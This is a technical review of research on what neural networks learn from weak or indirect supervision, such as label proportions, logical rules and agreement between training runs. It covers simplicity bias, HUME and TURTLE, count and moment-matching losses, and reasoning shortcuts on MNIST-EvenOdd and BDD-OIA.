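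The agreement score needs no labels for the new images, so it can't measure accuracy, but high accuracy guarantees high agreement. If the networks are right about a fraction a of the new images on average, their agreement is at least 2a − 1, because they can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Atanov and colleagues prove that a score of 0.85 guarantees only that the networks are at least 85 percent accurate on average under some labeling of the new images, which may have nothing to do with the intended labeling.

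The first experiment used 45,000 training images and 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10. It compared 20 human labelings, made by dividing the ten classes into two groups of five, with 20 random labelings, made by drawing a label for each image. A ResNet-18, a common image network, fit all 40 labelings perfectly on the training images. On the test images, agreement between two training runs was about 0.85 for the human labelings and close to 0.5 for the random ones. Two other kinds of network also agreed more on the human labelings, though their scores were lower. The gap appeared even when the two runs shared their starting weights and data order and differed only through tiny irregularities in the graphics card's computations.

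### Labelings that nobody intended

Atanov and colleagues search for other high-scoring labelings by using a third network to assign the labels. They train two new networks on these labels for 50 steps, then adjust the third network's weights to increase the agreement between the two. Full training takes far more than 50 steps, but the scores from the shorter training rank labelings in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92).

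Repeating this search tended to produce the same few labelings, so the final version learns a map that spreads the images evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Every flat cut through the sphere's center defines a labeling by dividing the images into two classes, and cuts at right angles give nearly unrelated labelings. The 32 labelings found this way scored about as high as the human ones. On average, any two of them matched on 51 percent of the images. The lowest possible value is 50 percent, because class names were swapped whenever that increased the match.

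Some of these labelings sort images by color, with blue sky or water in one group and orange in the other. At least one seems to depend on the background, and many have no pattern that people can easily see. Most human labelings did not closely match any of the discovered ones. On TinyImageNet, a larger collection with more closely related classes, the discovered labelings all scored above 0.8, while human labelings that divided the classes into two groups scored below 0.65.

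A labeling can have a high agreement score even if it would seem random to a person looking at the images. Atanov and colleagues labeled each image by whether one fixed pixel was greener than a threshold. The agreement score was about 0.98, and a trained network was 96 percent accurate on new images. Its accuracy hardly changed when they replaced all the other pixels with noise, but fell to 50 percent when they randomized only the fixed pixel.

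If several networks trained on the same constraints agree on new data, this is therefore weak evidence that they have learned the intended labeling.

In the experiment closest to training on constraints, Atanov and colleagues trained networks only on images that get the same label from two labelings, so the training labels fit both equally well. They then tested the networks on images where the two labelings differ. They tried this with pairs drawn from ten discovered and four human labelings. When one labeling had a sufficiently higher agreement score, the networks followed it. When the scores were close, the networks' answers matched neither labeling, but in most cases independently trained networks still agreed with each other, because they had learned a third labeling that nobody had proposed.

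These splits can greatly reduce test accuracy without changing any image or label. On photographs of faces, accuracy at recognizing blond hair was 94 percent with a random split but 42 percent with a split of this kind, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy fell from 78 to 41 percent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It fell from 59 to 29 percent on the thousand classes of ImageNet, where the rival labeling only partly matched the classes in training.

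### Random networks favor simple functions

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit their training data with simple functions. One explanation is that most settings of the weights produce a simple function, even before any training.

The smallest case can be worked out exactly (this is an original illustration, not a published result). Put four examples at the corners of a square, with coordinates x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 or −1. A single artificial neuron labels them by the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. If we draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from the same normal distribution centered on zero, the 16 possible labelings have very different chances:

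| Kind of labeling | How many | Chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| All four corners the same, or one side of the square against the opposite side | 6 | 10.8% |
| One corner against the other three | 8 | 4.4% |
| Two diagonal corners against the other two | 2 | 0 |

Suppose the four corners form a bag with two positives. Six labelings fit, but a random neuron that satisfies the constraint always labels the two corners on one side positive, with a 25 percent chance for each of the four sides. It never produces the two diagonal labelings, because a single neuron can't represent them, though a larger network could.

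*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) relies on a result for deep networks from Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019). The probability that random weights produce a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a > 0 and b don't depend on f. Each additional unit of description length lowers this bound by the same factor. The result shows that complex functions are rare, but because it gives only an upper bound, it doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common.

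Atanov and colleagues found something similar with real images. They ranked the images by the output of an untrained network and labeled them by splitting the ranking in the middle. These labelings had agreement scores of about 0.85, as high as the human ones. Labelings from 32 different untrained networks matched on 68 percent of the images on average, so random networks tend to produce similar labelings. The result depends on how the random weights are drawn.

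### Training finds smooth functions first

A second account is that networks learn low-frequency functions, which change slowly as the input changes, before high-frequency ones, which go up and down quickly. In the usual demonstration, a network trained on a sum of slow and fast waves fits the slow waves first.

The four corners show why this can happen. Suppose a training step that raises one corner's logit by 1 also raises the logits of the two neighboring corners by 0.4 and that of the opposite corner by 0.1. If the labels separate two opposite sides of the square, each corner shares its label with one neighbor but not with the other neighbor or the opposite corner. One step on each of the four corners then moves every logit toward its correct label by 1 + 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the labels pair diagonal corners, each corner shares its label only with the opposite corner, and the total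 is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3.

With labeled examples and a squared error, the error shrinks exponentially at these rates, so when 10 percent remains for the first labeling, 46 percent remains for the diagonal one. If the corners instead form a bag with two positives, the count loss amplifies the two patterns at rates in the same three-to-one ratio, by the same reasoning as the earlier growth-rate calculation. A network that could represent all six labelings would still tend to separate opposite sides, unless its starting weights strongly favored a diagonal.

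In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measure a network's complexity as the total amount its output rises and falls along straight lines between pairs of training examples. On a dataset about electricity, this complexity increased steadily during training in every kind of network they compared. This fits the idea that training starts with simple functions, but the networks ended at different levels of complexity, so the order of learning doesn't fully determine the function a network ends up with.

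### When several cues are equally good

The third kind of evidence comes from experiments in which each of several cues perfectly predicts the label. Scimeca and colleagues used images of simple shapes that varied in color, size, shape and orientation. In training, the four cues always changed together, so every image in one class might show a small white triangle at the same angle. The test images mixed the cues, so the networks' answers showed which one they had learned.

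The networks relied on color far more than on any other cue. Three kinds of network, each trained from ten random starts, were close to 100 percent accurate when the researchers scored them by color. Two of the three were about 33 percent accurate for every other cue, the accuracy expected from a network that uses color alone. The third, a ResNet, also used size, shape and orientation to some extent, in that order. When the researchers left color out of the competing cues, the networks relied mainly on size.

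On photographs of faces, where the cues were ethnicity, gender and age, no cue dominated as strongly, but all three kinds of network relied most on ethnicity and least on age. Together, these cues couldn't fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on images like those in training, so the networks probably also used something nobody had labeled.

Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order in which the ResNet preferred the cues to simplicity. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorize the labels for each cue. It needed about 1,200 weights for color, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, while 273,000 weights weren't enough for orientation. This matches the ResNet's order of preference. But the explanation is partly circular, because it uses ResNets to measure which cues are simple. Two quite different architectures also preferred color, which is more convincing evidence.

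They also tested how stable each solution is. They trained a network on one cue, changed its weights by a random amount and retrained it on the ambiguous images. Networks that used color returned to color even after large changes. Networks that used another cue gradually switched to color as the changes grew. Shape was more stable than size in this test, even though learning shape takes more weights, so complexity predicts the order only roughly.

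### The 2025 challenge

Teney and colleagues argue that simplicity bias can be changed and that it comes mainly from the architecture, although researchers have often attributed it to SGD. They focus on the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They instead let the function be any curve made of short straight segments, with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a new network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve accuracy on separate validation data.

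One test used images that each combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph, both of which predicted the label during training. A network with ReLU used only the digit, so when only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. With an activation function optimized for photographs, the same architecture relied much more on them, but its accuracy stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. With enough training, it again relied mainly on the digits.

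The outer loop needed labeled validation images to find this activation function. In those images, only the photograph predicted the label, so they provided the information that the ambiguous training set lacked. Designers with only the constraints would know that they can change the network's preference, but not which change favors the intended labeling.

Whether simplicity bias helps depends on the task. For ordinary image classification, learned activation functions were hardly better than ReLU, and those that started from ReLU ended close to another standard activation function. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. On 22 arithmetic tasks, a single learned activation function raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 percent.

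Standard networks prefer simple functions, and this preference suits many image tasks, but it depends on design choices. The optimizer also affects individual labels, since Gao and Jiang's SGD and Adam runs reached different labelings from the same starting networks.

### Searching for the most separable labeling

If networks prefer labelings that are easy to separate, one can search for such labelings directly and check whether they match human classes. In *The Pursuit of Human Labeling*, Gadetsky and Brbić (2023) introduced HUME, a method that does this with two sets of pretrained features. They assume that a linear classifier can separate human classes in almost any good set of features, but may be able to separate an accidental pattern in only one.

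HUME labels images using a nearly linear function of the first set of features. It trains a linear classifier on the second set to predict these labels for some of the images, and measures the classifier's error on the rest. It then adjusts the labeling to lower this error, without using any true labels. On CIFAR-10, a labeling's error had a correlation of 0.93 with its distance from the human classes.

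The table gives accuracy in percent on new images, after matching the groups to the true classes. CIFAR-100-20 has 20 broad classes, such as kinds of animals or vehicles.

| Method | STL-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means on both sets of features | 77.1 | 81.4 | 51.3 |
| HUME | 90.8 | 88.4 | 55.5 |
| Linear classifier trained on true labels | 88.9 | 89.5 | 72.5 |

HUME beats the supervised classifier on STL-10, but the comparison is uneven because the classifier uses only the first set of features. The k-means row shows that much of the accuracy comes from the features. On ImageNet's thousand classes, HUME reached 51.1 percent accuracy, ten points more than the best earlier method in the comparison.

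*Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (Gadetsky, Jiang and Brbić, 2024) shows that a simplified version of this objective favors labelings with a large margin, which is the distance between the boundary and the nearest example. If four examples are at the corners of a rectangle six units wide and two units high, separating left from right gives a margin of 3, and separating top from bottom gives a margin of 1. The objective therefore favors separating left from right, even if the designers wanted to separate top from bottom.

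TURTLE searches for the labeling with large margins in one or more sets of features at once. The margin is largest when every example is in the same class, which is a useless labeling, so TURTLE and HUME both reward an even spread over a given number of classes. In effect, they treat the whole dataset as one very large bag with roughly equal shares of each class, and use the features to choose among the enormous number of labelings that fit.

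Gadetsky and colleagues compared TURTLE with CLIP on 26 image datasets. CLIP is trained to match images with captions and can classify images from descriptions of the classes. TURTLE roughly matched CLIP's average accuracy using the same CLIP features but no descriptions. When it also used features from DINOv2, another pretrained model, it did better than CLIP on 15 of the datasets and reached 72.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

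How closely TURTLE's labelings match human classes varies a lot between datasets. With features from a smaller CLIP model and DINOv2, TURTLE was 99.7 percent accurate on kinds of flowers and 95.5 percent on satellite images, but only 57.0 percent on textures, 32.6 percent on car models and 25.3 percent on aircraft. On cars, methods given the class descriptions reached up to 62.1 percent with the CLIP features alone, so the labeling with the largest margin was probably based on something other than the model of the car. On 5 of the 26 datasets, TURTLE using only CLIP features came within three percentage points of a linear classifier trained on the true labels.

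*Unsupervised Transfer Clustering for Mitigating Cold Start in Active Prompt Learning* (2026) still describes HUME as based on the insight that human classes are generally linearly separable. The results on cars and aircraft suggest that a human labeling can be separable without being the most separable labeling.

### Why pretrained features may favor human classes

Atanov and colleagues started from raw pixels and found mostly labelings nobody had intended, while HUME and TURTLE start from pretrained features and often find human classes. Those features probably account for much of the difference. CLIP was trained on captions, which often name the object in the picture. Another of HUME's feature sets came from training on ImageNet-21k, whose images people had sorted into categories. Human categories therefore influenced the features, even though neither method uses labels for the new dataset.

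Training without labels or captions can also favor human classes. SimCLR trains a network to give an image similar features after random changes, including changes of color. When Atanov and colleagues used these features as the input to their labeling network, the labelings they discovered depended less on color and more on objects, such as vehicles against different backgrounds. More human labelings closely matched a discovered one, although the agreement score was still measured with networks trained on raw pixels. People choose which changes the features should ignore, and someone who wanted to classify images by color would have to leave out the color changes.

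How researchers choose pretrained features may also contribute. They commonly judge features by how accurately a linear classifier can recognize human classes from them, and Gadetsky and Brbić describe HUME as turning this test into an objective. If features become popular because they do well on the test, a search for separable labelings should tend to find human classes. Consistent with this, TURTLE's accuracy across the 26 datasets correlated at 0.87 with that of a linear classifier trained on true labels. Pretrained features should help less when people haven't used the intended labeling to choose them.

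### What carries over to constraints

In most of these experiments, the training labels were fixed and only the labels of new images were ambiguous. When a network trains on constraints, the labels of the training examples are ambiguous too. The same preferences probably apply, because the architecture and the optimizer are the same, but experiments with fixed labels don't establish this. The preferences might matter even more with constraints, because soft labels can reinforce one labeling's small early advantage. TURTLE is closer to this setting because it chooses labels for its training examples, but it explicitly searches for large margins, which ordinary training on bags or rules doesn't do.

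The constraints also limit which preferences can affect the result. Suppose each bag contains four random images, two of them positive, and a labeling based on color divides the images evenly and is unrelated to the intended one. The color labeling gives a bag the right share of positives with probability 6/16, so its chance of fitting ten bags is (6/16)^10, or about 1 in 18,000. A network that relies on color alone will almost certainly fail to match the shares, however easy color is to learn. If each bag instead contains images taken in the same place, color may fit much better, because it can vary from place to place along with the share of positives.

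Negation consistency offers no such protection, since by Farquhar and colleagues' theorem any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly.

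## Experiments with label proportions

Researchers can test what a network learns from proportions by using a dataset with known labels. They divide the training images into bags, compute the share of each class in each bag and hide the individual labels. After training the network on the shares, they score its predictions for single images from a separate test set.

In *Deep multi-class learning from label proportions*, Dulac-Arnold, Zeghidour and colleagues (2019) ran this test with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each. They drew bags of 1 to 1,024 images at random. With one image per bag, which is equivalent to ordinary labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten classes was above 90 percent. Accuracy hardly changed up to bags of 8 to 16 images, then fell by about 15 percent each time the bag size doubled. At around a thousand images per bag, it was close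 to the 10 percent expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy also began to fall sharply at about 16 images per bag.

Large bags are less informative for two reasons. There are fewer of them, since 50,000 images make 3,125 bags of 16 but only 48 bags of 1,024. Class shares also vary less from one large bag to another, which is the explanation Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give. In random bags of 16, a class's share typically differs from 10 percent by 7.5 percentage points, but in bags of 1,024 it differs by less than one point.

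A network that ignores the images and predicts 10 percent for every class therefore has a typical error of less than one point on the largest bags, even though it can't distinguish one image from another. The main result tables in this literature report accuracy on single examples but not the error on shares, so they don't show how closely the less accurate networks matched their bags. Gao and Jiang's runs with bags of four are more direct evidence, because those networks matched every count and still mislabeled many images.

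### Penalizing indecision

The usual baseline is proportion matching, the loss on each bag's average prediction. For several classes, its usual form is

−(sum over classes of known share × log of average prediction).

Unlike the count loss, it doesn't penalize a network for uncertain predictions. The table compares the two losses for a bag of two examples, one of them positive.

| Predictions | Average | Proportion loss | Probability of exactly one positive | Count loss |
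|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

For this bag, 0.69 is the lowest possible proportion loss, so training on this bag alone would not change a network that predicts 0.5 for both examples. Variation between bags can still push its predictions toward 0 or 1. Theory supports proportion matching when some available classifier labels every example correctly, but *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* shows that proportion matching can fail when none does.

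The count loss is hard to compute for large bags with many classes. *Learning from Label Proportions via Proportional Value Classification* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles one class at a time, such as "cat or not cat". For each bag, the method computes the probability of every possible number of cats and trains the network to make the true number likely. A fast algorithm keeps this about as quick as proportion matching, whereas a direct count loss for all ten classes was too slow for bags of 16.

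Ma and colleagues prove that the probabilities of each possible number of positives in a bag determine the network's predictions for the bag, except for their order. For two examples with predictions of 0.9 and 0.2, the probabilities of zero, one and two positives are 0.08, 0.74 and 0.18. The predictions must add up to the expected number of positives, 0.74 + 2 × 0.18 = 1.1, and their product must be the probability of two positives, 0.18. Only 0.9 and 0.2 meet both conditions, but either example could have the 0.9. Ma and colleagues say the network assigns the predictions to the right examples across bags because it can learn features, but they don't test this explanation separately.

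Exact counts improve accuracy more when bags are larger. On K-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, they raised accuracy from 93.2 to 96.6 percent with random bags of 4, and from 28.3 to 96.4 percent with bags of 128. On SVHN, a collection of house number photographs, they raised accuracy from 43.2 to 93.6 percent with bags of 128.

In one plotted example with bags of 128 images, proportion matching left the network's predictions for individual images uncertain throughout training. Its low accuracy is therefore at least partly due to not settling on any labeling, rather than learning a wrong one. One bag of 128 images with ten nearly equal classes has about 10^120 admissible labelings. Penalizing uncertain predictions doesn't favor any of them, yet on K-MNIST it was enough to bring the network close to the intended labeling. Either the differences between bags or the network's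 inductive bias must have favored that labeling, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

### The same loss can give very different results

Most of the 2026 evidence comes from three papers with Tianhao Ma as first author. Besides exact counts, they introduce moment matching and LLP-DC, which uses dual proportion constraints. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random bags.

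| Paper | Method | 16 per bag | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proportional Value Classification* | Proportion matching | 74.7 | 68.5 | 60.5 | 49.2 |
| *Proportional Value Classification* | Exact counts | 84.5 | 82.4 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| *Moment Matching* | Proportion matching | 93.5 | 90.1 | 75.2 | 60.0 |
| *Moment Matching* | Exact counts | 92.0 | 90.6 | 83.8 | 64.4 |
| *Moment Matching* | Moment matching | 94.0 | 92.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 |
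| *Dual-proportion Constraints* | Proportion matching | 91.6 | 88.6 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
| *Dual-proportion Constraints* | LLP-DC | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 94.5 |
| *Dual-proportion Constraints* | True labels for every image | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Accuracy depends heavily on the network and the rest of the training procedure. With bags of 128 examples, training on exact counts reached 76 percent accuracy in one paper and 64 percent in another. With bags of 16, it did much better than proportion matching in the first paper and slightly worse in the second.

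The difference is even larger for ROT, a method introduced by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues. It estimates soft labels whose average is close to the known shares, then trains the network on them. In their own tests, it did about as well as proportion matching. On CIFAR-10 with bags of 128, its accuracy was 34 percent in the exact-count paper, 35 percent in the moment-matching paper and 92 percent in the LLP-DC paper. The LLP-DC setup also trained the network on strongly altered copies of the images, which may account for much of the difference.

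### Requiring the same answer after image changes

Consistency training requires a network to give an image and an altered copy the same label. This makes it harder for the network to match a bag's label proportions by memorizing an arbitrary label for each image, because it must also give that label to the altered copies. The training therefore favors labelings based on features that the alterations preserve.

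As with SimCLR, the result can depend on which changes the designers choose. Ma and colleagues use mirror images as altered copies on most datasets but use small shifts instead on SVHN, presumably because a mirrored digit may no longer look like the same digit. This restricts the network to labelings that give an image and its shifted copy the same label, without providing any image's label.

LLP-VAT adds a consistency penalty to proportion matching, so comparing the two shows roughly what the penalty contributes. With the penalty and bags of 128, accuracy rose from 25.9 to 37.4 percent on CIFAR-100 but fell from 65.0 to 63.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Consistency alone therefore doesn't explain the 94.5 percent that LLP-DC reaches on CIFAR-10. Most of these baseline figures come from an earlier paper by the same first author, so small differences could reflect how each method was run.

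### Letting similar examples share a label

*Learning from Label Proportions with Instance-wise Consistency* (2022) divides existing methods into those that compute a loss for each bag and those that compute a loss for each example. Methods in the second group often need pseudo-labels, which are provisional labels that the training procedure assigns.

Havaldar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Label Proportions*, choose pseudo-labels by assuming that similar examples usually have the same label. They give every possible labeling a probability proportional to

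exp(−λ₁ × squared count errors − λ₂ × disagreements between neighbors),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty, and closer neighbors count for more.

For example, suppose the pairs {a, b} and {c, d} each contain one positive, a is similar to c, and b is similar to d. Suppose also that the counts must match exactly and that each disagreement between similar examples divides a labeling's weight by e ≈ 2.72. The labelings "a and c positive" and "b and d positive" have no disagreements, so each has weight 1. The other two admissible labelings each have two disagreements, so each has a weight of about 0.14. Similarity makes the first two labelings more likely than the other two but doesn't break the tie between them.

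The next case adds an example e that is similar to a and comes from a bag in which every example is positive. The labeling "a and c positive" keeps its weight of 1, while the weight of "b and d positive" falls to 0.37. Over all four admissible labelings, a is now positive with a probability of 73 percent and c with a probability of 68 percent. The uniform bag affects c through a, even though c has no direct connection to e.

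Listing every labeling is impossible for a large dataset, so Havaldar and colleagues use belief propagation, which approximates each example's label probability by repeatedly updating it using the estimates for connected examples. They round these probabilities to pseudo-labels and train a network on both the pseudo-labels and the bag shares. They then use the network's features to find new neighbors and repeat the procedure, usually once or twice.

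The method beat earlier ones by up to 15 percent on standard tabular datasets, such as one for predicting income from census data, and by up to 7 percent on images. On Criteo, a large collection of advertising data, the gain was at most 0.8 percent. Using only each example's nearest neighbor gave most of the benefit, while removing half of the neighbor connections significantly reduced performance. Similarity between examples was therefore important to how the method chose labels. The method would favor a wrong labeling if the features made examples similar in a way the designers didn't care about.

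### Choosing labels that match each bag

LLP-DC trains a network on each bag's class proportions and on pseudo-labels that match them. It chooses the labeling that is most probable under the network's predictions, among all those that match the proportions. Suppose two of a bag's four examples are positive, and the network's predicted probabilities of a positive label are 0.9, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2. LLP-DC labels the first two examples positive and the third negative, even though the third's predicted probability is just above 0.5.

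The method skips pseudo-labels to which the network gives a probability below 0.6, so in this round it ignores the third label, "negative", which has a probability of only 0.45. It then trains the network to predict the remaining labels on strongly altered copies of the images. If the network had started by favoring the wrong two examples, the method would have reinforced that choice instead, since those labels also match the bag's label proportions.

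Ma and colleagues tested the method without the loss on pseudo-labels, which leaves ordinary proportion matching. Accuracy fell, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of matching pseudo-labels to the bag, because dropping that loss also removes training on strongly altered copies.

SoftMatch is a closer comparison because it also trains on pseudo-labels and altered images. In this experiment it used the proportion loss too, but its pseudo-labels don't have to match the bag's label proportions. On CIFAR-10 with bags of 128, SoftMatch reached 93.9 percent and LLP-DC reached 94.5 percent. On CIFAR-100 with bags of 32, SoftMatch fell to 2.4 percent, while LLP-DC reached 79.9 percent. The two methods also weight uncertain labels differently, but the results suggest that matching the proportions helps mainly by preventing training from collapsing.

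LLP-DC still loses accuracy as bags get larger. On miniImageNet, which has a hundred classes, its accuracy fell from 66.9 percent with bags of 16 to 19.0 percent with bags of 128. A network trained on the true labels reached 74.0 percent. With bags of 16, an earlier pseudo-label method, L²P-AHIL, did better than LLP-DC, at 70.3 percent.

### Matching more than the average

Moment matching also penalizes uncertain predictions. Proportion matching is its first-order case. The pair statistics are second-order, and moment matching can also use third-order statistics for groups of three, and so on.

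Higher orders matter more as bags grow. Suppose a bag of 128 has 13 cats. The chance that two different examples are both cats is (13/128) × (12/127), or 0.96 percent. A network that gives every example a 13/128 probability of being a cat predicts 1.03 percent, which is only about 7 percent too high. For eight different examples, it overestimates the chance that all are cats by a factor of about 13. The larger error makes uncertain predictions easier to detect, although groups of eight cats are rare and have little weight in the loss.

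A test with blood-cell images supports the use of higher orders. Ma and colleagues measured macro-F1, a score that accounts for both missed cells and false alarms and weights the 13 cell types equally. Proportion matching scored 29.1 percent, and moment matching up to the third order scored 51.8 percent. Using statistics up to the fifth order raised the score to 66.4 percent, and using those up to the eighth raised it to 69.8 percent.

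They also tested moment matching inside LLP-GAN, which combines proportion matching with training to tell real images from generated ones. Replacing only the proportion loss improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all 12 combinations of bag size and bag construction, by up to 13.4 percentage points. The network and the bags stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in loss.

Moment matching did not outperform proportion matching on miniImageNet with random bags of 128, where it was 8.5 percent accurate, compared with 10.0 percent for proportion matching. That experiment used statistics only up to the third order, because higher orders take a lot of computation with a hundred classes.

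### How the bags were made

The exact-count and moment-matching papers also test two other ways to build bags, because real bags often aren't random. Clustered bags draw most of their images from a few groups with similar features. For preset-share bags, the researchers first draw the class shares at random and then choose images to match them.

Clustering similar images into bags made the task easier when the bags were large. On CIFAR-100 with bags of 128, proportion matching was 46.1 percent accurate with clustered bags and 17.7 percent with random ones. Similar images often belong to the same class, so class proportions probably varied more from bag to bag when the bags were clustered. Clusters based on something unrelated to the classes, such as the background, might not have helped.

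Bags with preset shares show how much this variation matters. The table gives the accuracy of proportion matching on CIFAR-10, as reported in the moment-matching paper. The typical variation in a class's share comes from a separate calculation based on how the bags were made, which ignores the rounding needed to put whole images into preset-share bags.

| Bag size | Random bags: variation | Random bags: accuracy | Preset shares: variation | Preset shares: accuracy |
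|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.5 points | 93.5% | 3.0 points | 91.0% |
| 32 | 5.3 points | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 70.4% |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 75.2% | 3.0 points | 65.4% |
| 128 | 2.7 points | 60.0% | 3.0 points | 61.4% |

With up to 64 images per bag, label shares varied more in random bags than in bags with preset shares, and random bags gave higher accuracy. With 128 images per bag, the preset shares varied slightly more and gave slightly higher accuracy. Bags of the same size can therefore differ greatly in how well they identify the intended labeling.

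The blood-cell test is closer to a real application because it groups cells by patient. Its training set has 219 patient bags and 26 artificial bags for cells from unknown patients, and the test cells come from other patients. A labeling based on one patient's staining or blood chemistry should therefore do poorly on the test. Moment matching reached 93.9 percent accuracy, while proportion matching reached 77.4 percent with a standard deviation of 13 points over three runs. That variation between runs suggests that the patient bags alone didn't determine what the network learned.

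These scores may be optimistic. For the standard image datasets in the moment-matching paper, Ma and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached at any point in each run. For the blood cells, they choose the version of the network with the highest macro-F1 on the test set. Both choices require true labels, which someone with only proportions wouldn't have. Selecting results this way could particularly favor a method whose accuracy peaks early and then falls.

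### No experiment with a planted rival

None of these experiments includes a rival feature that fits the bag shares as well as the intended classes do. Good results on CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to classes that are easy for networks to learn. Atanov and colleagues found that networks trained separately on divisions of these classes largely agree on new images, so the classes match the networks' inductive biases even without bags. The low scores on miniImageNet don't show that networks learned a rival feature, because the networks could also have failed to settle on one labeling or had too little information.

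A direct test could use bags of cat and bird photographs. In each bag, researchers would tint as many photographs as there are cats, choosing which ones to tint at random. Labeling the tinted photographs "cat" would match the proportion of cats in every bag, just as the intended labeling does. The network's answers on new photographs, with tints unrelated to the animal, would show which labeling it had learned. It could well learn the tint labeling, since the networks in Scimeca and colleagues' experiments strongly tended to use color.

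## Experiments with logical rules

In many experiments with logical rules, researchers deliberately choose the rule and the training examples so that at least one wrong labeling of the concepts still gives every answer correctly.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

A common test is MNIST-EvenOdd, named after MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each example is a pair of digit images labeled with its sum. The training set has only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. A network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right. For example, it can read a 4 and an 8 as a 5 and a 7, which also add up to 12.

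BDD-OIA, which is closer to a real application, consists of dashcam images labeled with the actions open to the car (move forward, stop, turn left or turn right). A rule derives these actions from 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light". One concept, "road clear", follows from the others, which leaves 2^20 combinations, or about a million. Xu counted 812,250 that lead to "stop" with no turn allowed. Another concept, "follow", never affects the action. It is one of three reasons to move forward, but the road is clear whenever nothing requires the car to stop, and a clear road is already a sufficient reason. Training on actions alone therefore can't teach a network what "follow" means.

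Researchers report one score for the answers and one for the concepts. A low concept score could mean that training failed, so it indicates a reasoning shortcut only when the answer score is high.

Marconato and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of training on a rule. DeepProbLog calculates the exact probability of each answer from the concept probabilities. The second method uses the semantic loss and predicts the answer with a separate layer. Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) use fuzzy logic. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, as percentages averaged over ten runs.

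| Test and method | Answer score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the networks classified almost no digits correctly. On BDD-OIA, a network trained directly on concept labels scored only 60.3 on concepts, so the shortcut accounts for about 21 points of the shortfall.

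Newer papers show the same pattern. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports concept accuracies of 8 to 13 percent for the same three methods on MNIST-EvenOdd. It reports a concept score of only 8 percent for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, so concept scores from different papers aren't directly comparable.

### Shortcuts in ordinary arithmetic

MNIST-EvenOdd deliberately leaves out most pairs of digits. Xu instead used random pairs, which include every combination. For each of ten random seeds, Xu trained one small network on sums and another on products. Each network classified both images in a pair and learned from 6,000 pairs without digit labels, using the semantic loss. Every network got more than 99.8 percent of its training answers right. Xu then tested them all on the same 2,000 new pairs, 20 for each of the 100 combinations.

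When every combination occurs in training, no fixed misreading of the digits fits all the answers, so a shortcut in this experiment is an error on a single pair, where the network misreads at least one digit but still gets the answer right. Xu also repeated the experiment with a separate reader for each position.

| Network and task | Both digits right | Digit wrong, answer right | Answer wrong |
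|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, sum | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| One reader, product | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Two readers, sum | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Two readers, product | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

All 195 shortcuts in the product task occurred where the product was zero. If the network assigns a 99 percent probability to one image being a zero, it assigns at least 99 percent to the product being zero, whatever the other image shows. The loss is then close to its minimum, so training on that pair does little to correct the prediction for the other digit.

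### Permitted, realizable, selected

Xu uses the experiment to separate three influences on shortcuts, beginning with the symmetries of the rule. A symmetry is a renaming of values that turns every solution into another solution. For the product zero, exchanging 3 and 5 in the second position is a symmetry, which turns (0, 3) into (0, 5). Exchanging 0 and 3 there isn't, because it would turn (5, 0) into (5, 3), whose product is 15. Symmetry therefore explains the shortcut of reading (0, 3) as (0, 5), but not the shortcut of reading it as (0, 0). By this test, symmetry explains 66 of the first 94 shortcuts. In 26 of the other 28, the network misreads a nonzero digit as zero.

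The architecture limits which renamings a network can carry out consistently. Two separate readers can rename digits differently in each position, but a single reader has to rename them the same way in both. It therefore can't turn (1, 1) into (0, 2), although both pairs sum to 2. Under this stricter definition of renaming, twelve more answers have solutions that no renaming connects: the even sums from 2 to 16 and the products 4, 9, 16 and 36.

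Optimization determines which of the possible errors occur. At the twelve additional answers, the single-reader networks produced no shortcuts in 12,000 tests, and neither did the networks with two readers. Xu concludes that symmetry shows where shortcuts could occur but doesn't predict where they will.

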